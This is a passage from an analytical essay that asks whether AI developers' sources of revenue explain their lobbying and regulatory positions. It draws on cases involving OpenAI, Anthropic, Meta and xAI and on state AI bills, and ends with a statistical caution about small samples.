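Some lobbying leaves even less of a public record. *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (Shaw, 2026) reports that a dozen congressional aides flew to Austin to meet executives and lobbyists from Google, Nvidia, Dell, Samsung and other companies that wanted Congress to preempt state AI laws. Outsiders can tell from the trip which companies had access to the aides, but not which clauses they asked for.

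### Campaign money

Leading the Future is a network of political committees that can raise unlimited sums. It started in August 2025 and said it had raised $125 million by the end of that year. Its main backers included the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The group wants a single national framework for AI. Its first target was Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act.

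OpenAI welcomed the weakened version of the RAISE Act that Governor Hochul signed, while its president, Greg Brockman, was helping to pay for a campaign against the bill's sponsor. Brockman donated as an individual, so his donation is direct evidence of his own views but only indirect evidence of the company's, although he has a large personal stake in its income.

Meta funds its own committees, so there is less doubt about whose interests they serve. By February 2026 it had committed about $65 million to committees focused on state elections, including the American Technology Excellence Project and another in California. This spending fits the prediction that an advertising company will try to limit state rules. But Meta also faces state bills on social media and children, so we can't tell from the total how much it cares about catastrophic-risk laws.

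In February 2026, Anthropic gave $20 million, about 0.4% of its 2025 revenue, to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favor AI safeguards. The gift is good evidence that Anthropic will pay to have AI regulated, which few companies do, but much weaker evidence of the kind of regulation it wants. Public First Action opposes federal preemption unless Congress adopts stronger safeguards, and eight months after the gift Anthropic was promising to rewrite the preemption clause in its own draft.

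These donations are also small compared with what a single clause can be worth. At Anthropic's third-quarter sales rate, $20 million is roughly what the company would lose from a one-day delay to a new model that would raise company sales by a tenth.

### Research on influence

Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 AI policy experts for a 2024 study of regulatory capture. Fifteen said the industry influences policy through agenda-setting, which means affecting which problems and solutions officials consider. Thirteen named advocacy, such as lobbying, and ten named influence over academic research. If these experts are right, much of the industry's influence comes before anyone drafts a bill, so letters and amendments show only part of it. But the interviews record experts' impressions and cannot show how often any of these channels changed a law.

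Rui-Jie Yew and Brian Judge argued in 2025 that companies can use safety work to avoid regulation. By developing their own evaluations and standards, companies can steer officials towards voluntary systems that the industry controls. OpenAI's letter to California closely fits this argument, because the company offered a voluntary testing agreement as a substitute for duties under state law. Such evaluations can still find real dangers, so a company's use of them in lobbying does not prove that it started them for that purpose.

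Companies also influence policy by supplying information, so an outsider can check whether a company supports each change it requests with test results, cost figures or examples. OpenAI's letter to Newsom, for instance, doesn't estimate what duplicate rules would cost. But a request with little evidence can still be right, and a company may save its best evidence for private meetings.

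## Separating revenue from other explanations

OpenAI and Anthropic disagreed over the Massachusetts evaluations when both earned most of their money from businesses. Whatever divided them then may also explain earlier positions that seemed to follow from revenue.

### What else could explain a company's position

The founders' beliefs are the most obvious alternative explanation. A founder who thinks AI could cause a catastrophe should support strict rules even when they are expensive, and keep supporting them when the company's income changes.

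Employees can also push a company towards or away from regulation, because skilled researchers can easily move to a rival. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling very advanced AI, and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, both moved to Anthropic in 2024. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic split over new AI law targeting catastrophic risks*, two other former employees, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, publicly criticized OpenAI for opposing SB 1047 and praised Anthropic's handling of the bill. But employees often own shares and do not always favor caution. When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, nearly all the staff threatened to leave for Microsoft unless he returned.

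The table lists seven explanations and a case that each one has trouble with.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A case that fits badly |
|---|---|---|
| Founders' beliefs | Positions stay the same when income changes | Altman asked for licensing in 2023 and later rejected it |
| Staff pressure | Positions move after protests or departures | OpenAI opposed SB 1047 after losing safety researchers |
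| Size and market rank | Leaders accept fixed costs and smaller rivals resist them | Musk backed SB 1047 when xAI was small |
| Investors and cloud partners | A developer sides with its backers | Anthropic leaned towards SB 1047 while Google, its investor, objected |
| Legal structure | Companies with a public mission accept more regulation | A nonprofit controlled OpenAI when it opposed SB 1047 |
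| Political alignment | Positions follow the company's political allies | Musk backed a Democrat's bill weeks after endorsing Trump |
| Closeness to compliance | Companies support rules they already follow | OpenAI opposed SB 1047 although it had promised to test its models |

Legal structure is an especially poor explanation for the companies' positions on SB 1047. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors may weigh a stated public purpose against profit. xAI had the same status but gave it up by May 2024, three months before Musk backed the bill. OpenAI was the only one of the three to oppose the bill, even though it had the strongest formal commitment to the public, with a nonprofit board that owed its duty to humanity rather than to investors.

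How close a company already is to compliance is harder to separate from revenue because it partly depends on how the company makes money. Banks, for example, expect security audits from their suppliers, so comparing only companies with equally good audits would hide this effect of selling to banks. SB 1047 is also an unclear case because Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, argued that it required only safety tests that large developers had already promised to do, but it would have added penalties for failing to do them.

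### When beliefs choose the revenue model

Anthropic's founders left OpenAI partly because they disagreed with its approach to safety. They then built a company that sells mainly to businesses and carries no advertisements. If the same beliefs led them to choose that business model and to support regulation, the company would have done both even if revenue had no effect on its politics.

If cautious founders tend to choose business customers, selling to businesses can appear to increase support for strict rules even when it has no effect. In a hypothetical group of 100 developers, half have cautious founders. Of these founders, 80% sell to businesses and 80% support strict rules, regardless of what they sell. Among the other founders, both figures are 20%. As a result, 34 of the 50 business sellers support strict rules, compared with 16 of the 50 consumer companies. Selling to businesses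 appears to raise support from 32% to 68%, but the founders' caution accounts for the whole difference.

A company's income can also shape its leaders' beliefs. In August 2026 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, which argues that advanced AI is safest when billions of people have it. He contrasted Meta with laboratories that build AI for companies and governments. This view suits a business that needs a mass audience. PPC Land, a trade publication, counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and none of "advertising", the source of $59.36 billion of Meta's revenue in a single quarter. Zuckerberg may be sincere, but he has run an advertising company for most of his adult life, and an outsider cannot tell how much that experience shaped his view.

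Some critics think the founders' beliefs hardly matter in the long run, because a frontier developer needs billions of dollars from investors and computing suppliers who expect a return. Anthropic's refusal to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude is evidence against the strongest version of this argument. The argument is more convincing for decisions that would make a company lose its place at the frontier, and no large developer has yet given up that place voluntarily.

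### Meta before and after Muse Spark

Meta's case seems to avoid this problem because its founder, Mark Zuckerberg, stayed in charge while its approach to selling AI changed. In 2024 Zuckerberg said Meta could afford to give away its Llama models because selling access to them was not its business. But rivals earned more by selling access to closed models (Fortune, 2026), and Llama 4 disappointed developers when it came out in April 2025. On April 8, 2026, Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights. *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang* (Kahn, 2026) reported that the model ran mainly in Meta's own applications and that only selected partners could use it through an API.

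If Meta objected to regulation mainly because its weights were open, its objections should have softened after the launch. In its 2024 letter on SB 1047, the company complained of "unrealistic obligations on open source providers", according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta steps up criticism of California Democrats trying to regulate AI*. It also objected that there were no agreed benchmarks for the safety tests the bill required. The first complaint is much weaker for a developer that keeps its weights private, but the second applies to any model.

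Meta kept resisting binding rules but gave different reasons. In the August essay, Zuckerberg warned that slowing American releases "even by a month" could put the country's lead at risk. He proposed giving the government partly trained versions of new models so officials could fix weaknesses in critical systems without delaying a release. Meta's independent directors would approve the safety criteria for its models and check each release against them. These offers give outsiders more access than Meta promised before, but no regulator could enforce them, and Zuckerberg holds most of the votes that elect the directors.

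*Washington's two AI regulator options are both industry-run* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that Zuckerberg privately raised concerns about a national AI regulator in a mid-August call with President Trump. In September, Zuckerberg (2026) called the use of independent evaluators "industry best practice" and said other developers could "just do this too". Representative Ro Khanna, a Democrat whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, claimed in October that Zuckerberg had drafted a voluntary AI pledge that Trump promoted. Khanna (2026) complained that the pledge had no penalties or timeline.

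The comparison is less useful than it first appears because Meta never fully gave up open weights, so it still had a reason to oppose rules that would burden open developers. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Meta hoped from the start to open later versions of Muse Spark, and that it released the weights of a smaller model, Muse Glimmer, in August. In October, Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced the weights of a version of Muse Spark under a license with limited commercial terms. Kitson's *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (2026) reports that Meta kept a more advanced model, Muse Wonder, closed.

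Meta's income also changed much less than its release policy. Even if API access had brought in $1 billion a quarter, it would have supplied less than 2% of combined advertising and API revenue. We would expect steady opposition from an advertising company, but we would also expect it given Zuckerberg's beliefs or Meta's position in the market. A company trying to catch up has little reason to accept a slowdown that would keep it behind its rivals.

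In July 2025, nine months before the closed launch of Muse Spark, Zuckerberg cited safety when he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source", as quoted in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*. Xu and colleagues instead treat openness as a commercial choice that depends on a developer's competitors and its prospects for future business. Both motives could have led to the closed launch, and Meta's later return to open weights does not settle which was stronger.

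### OpenAI from 2023 to 2026

On May 16, 2023, Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee for a new agency that would license the most capable AI models and could revoke those licenses. He also proposed independent audits and safety standards, including tests of whether a model could copy itself and escape. In May 2025, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI.

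The table lists OpenAI's main positions alongside its sources of income. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, gave the 75% figure in October 2024.

| Date | Position or action | Main income at the time |
|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Asked for federal licensing | Paid ChatGPT subscriptions were three months old |
| August 2024 | Opposed SB 1047 | Consumers, at about 75% |
| May 2025 | Opposed required approval before release | Mostly consumers |
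| August 2025 | Released open-weight models; asked California to accept substitutes for its own rules | Mostly consumers |
| May 2026 | Endorsed yearly audits in Illinois | Consumers, with businesses close behind |
| August 2026 | Asked California to strengthen SB 53; opposed the Massachusetts evaluations | Mostly businesses |

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 may have been consistent with Altman's earlier call for a federal agency, since the company objected mainly because it was a state bill. Wiener replied that OpenAI had not criticized specific provisions and was deferring to a Congress that had not acted. But a preference for federal rules cannot explain Altman's 2025 testimony, because by then he was rejecting the kind of approval he had once asked Congress to require.

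OpenAI's revenue growth fits the change better than the shift between consumers and businesses does. According to Friar, annualized revenue rose from about $2 billion at the end of 2023 to $6 billion a year later and more than $20 billion at the end of 2025. Delaying a model that would have raised sales by 10% for one month would have cost about $17 million at the end-of-2023 rate and $167 million at the end-of-2025 rate.

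OpenAI's market position could also explain why its support for licensing declined. When Altman first testified, two months after GPT-4's release, OpenAI had no close competitor, so licensing might have protected its lead. By 2025 several companies had comparable models. Politics is another possible explanation, since Trump took office in January 2025 and wanted fewer restrictions on AI. Revenue, market position and politics all predict less support for licensing over the same two years, so the timing cannot distinguish between them.

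Competition is a more likely reason than revenue for OpenAI's release of open-weight models on August 5, 2025. The release came seven months after DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, drew worldwide attention with a free model. OpenAI kept its best models closed and licensed the smaller, open ones for free commercial use, so the release had little to do with new income. A week later, OpenAI sent California its letter on "harmonizing" state rules, whose argument did not depend on whether a model was open.

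The shift towards business customers may have contributed to OpenAI's endorsement of audits in 2026. But it cannot explain why, in August, the company both supported a stronger law in California and opposed a stricter one in Massachusetts.

### Companies with similar income

Comparing companies that earn money in similar ways holds the revenue model roughly constant. If they still disagree about a rule, something other than the revenue model must explain the disagreement.

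Anthropic's position on AI regulation differs from that of most companies that sell to businesses. IBM, Cohere and Mistral have mostly favored rules on how people use AI rather than on the models. Microsoft, which also sells largely to businesses, opposed SB 1047 in 2024, as did Google and Meta. All three sent lawmakers long letters, according to Local News Matters (2024), while Anthropic moved towards support. Anthropic's beliefs could plausibly explain its choice, but Microsoft also differed in other ways that could explain the contrast, since it was OpenAI's largest backer and had a much wider range of products to protect.

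OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2026 are easier to compare. Both trained frontier models, earned tens of billions of dollars a year and wanted to sell shares to the public. But Anthropic was probably closer to complying with the Massachusetts proposal. OpenAI still had a huge consumer audience, and a critical public evaluation could help the users and families suing it. The two companies' income was therefore less alike than the share from businesses suggests. Anthropic's long record of warning about catastrophic risk is still the simplest explanation for its support of the proposal, because a company guided only by revenue would have had good reason to stay neutral.

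xAI and OpenAI both sold chatbot subscriptions when they disagreed about SB 1047. Musk's beliefs could explain the difference, since he had long warned about AI, but he was also suing OpenAI at the time and may have liked a bill that would burden a larger rival. Two years later, Musk and Altman both supported Amodei's call for a coordinated slowdown in AI development, while Zuckerberg distanced Meta from it, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). By then xAI was part of SpaceX, which supplied computing to Anthropic, so xAI and OpenAI were no longer closely comparable. Supporting a slowdown in principle also didn't commit Musk or Altman to any particular law.

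Google and Meta both depend on advertising, but they have disagreed about outside scrutiny more than once. Google signed the EU code of practice that Meta refused. *The US is pressing Meta to let it review its AI* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Meta was the only major US developer that had not agreed to a voluntary federal review of its models. *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'* (Hale, 2026) reports that Google was already taking part and that Meta said it hoped to sign soon. Google's cloud customers may want such reviews, so revenue could explain part of this difference too, though an outsider who labeled both simply as advertising companies would miss it.

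### How little six companies can prove

Suppose two of six developers sell mainly to businesses, and only one of the six supports a bill. If revenue had no effect, each developer would be equally likely to be the supporter, so there would be a one in three chance that the supporter sold mainly to businesses. Correctly predicting that the supporter would be one of those two is therefore hardly evidence that revenue matters.

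Even if both business sellers supported the bill and the other four companies did not, that would be weak evidence of a link to revenue. There are 15 ways to choose two companies from six, so the match would have a one in 15 probability of occurring by chance. Many researchers want a result that chance would produce less than one time in 20.

The problem grows when an outsider tries several explanations and keeps the one that fits. Imagine that each of the seven rival explanations picks out a different pair of companies as likely supporters, with no connection between the choices. Each has a one in three chance of including the single supporter. The chance that at least one succeeds is

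1 − (2/3)⁷

or about 94%. Somebody who looks for an explanation after the company has announced its position will nearly always find one.

More bills help less than one might hope, because a company that supports one safety bill is likely to support the next. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent observations as

N / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where N is the number of positions, m is the average number per company and ρ (rho) measures how alike one company's positions are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. The 23 positions checked against the revenue predictions came from six companies, so m is about 3.8. If ρ were 0.6, an invented but reasonable figure, those 23 positions would be worth about 8.5 independent ones. The estimate would be lower still because some companies took many more positions than others.

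### What better evidence would look like

A more convincing test would start with dated positions on many bills, including bills that failed, and record which draft each company was responding to. For example, Anthropic's official position on California's SB 1047 was "support if amended", and a record of only its later letter to Governor Newsom would omit the amendments it had asked for. Someone who does not know the companies' revenue should classify the positions, since ambiguous ones are easy to interpret as support for a theory.

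The test would also need audited figures for how much each company earns from consumers, businesses, governments, advertising and cloud partners. Anthropic's share prospectus is a start, although its business and consumer revenue categories overlap. Separate figures for AI revenue at Google, Microsoft and Meta would make their positions easier to compare. Each company's revenue breakdown should come from the months before it took each position, because a company's main source of income can change within a year, as OpenAI's did.

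The most useful evidence would come from a company whose sources of income changed while a similar company's did not. A comparison of OpenAI with Anthropic, which sells no advertising, may provide it if advertising grows to a large share of OpenAI's revenue. Suppose both companies now accept 60% of proposed limits on how long people may use a chatbot and how companies may use their conversations. If, after two years of advertising, OpenAI accepted 30% and Anthropic 50%, OpenAI's figure would have fallen by 20 percentage points more than Anthropic's. That would be a reasonable first estimate of advertising's effect, provided no other event, such as a lost lawsuit, had affected only one of them.

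OpenAI chose to sell advertising, though, and the change of priorities behind that choice could also alter its politics directly. A change in income that a company did not choose would avoid this problem. The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic came close because it took away government income against the company's wishes, but it also gave Anthropic a new reason to fear officials with power over its models. A sudden loss of income for a reason unrelated to AI policy, such as a large customer going bankrupt, would be a better test.
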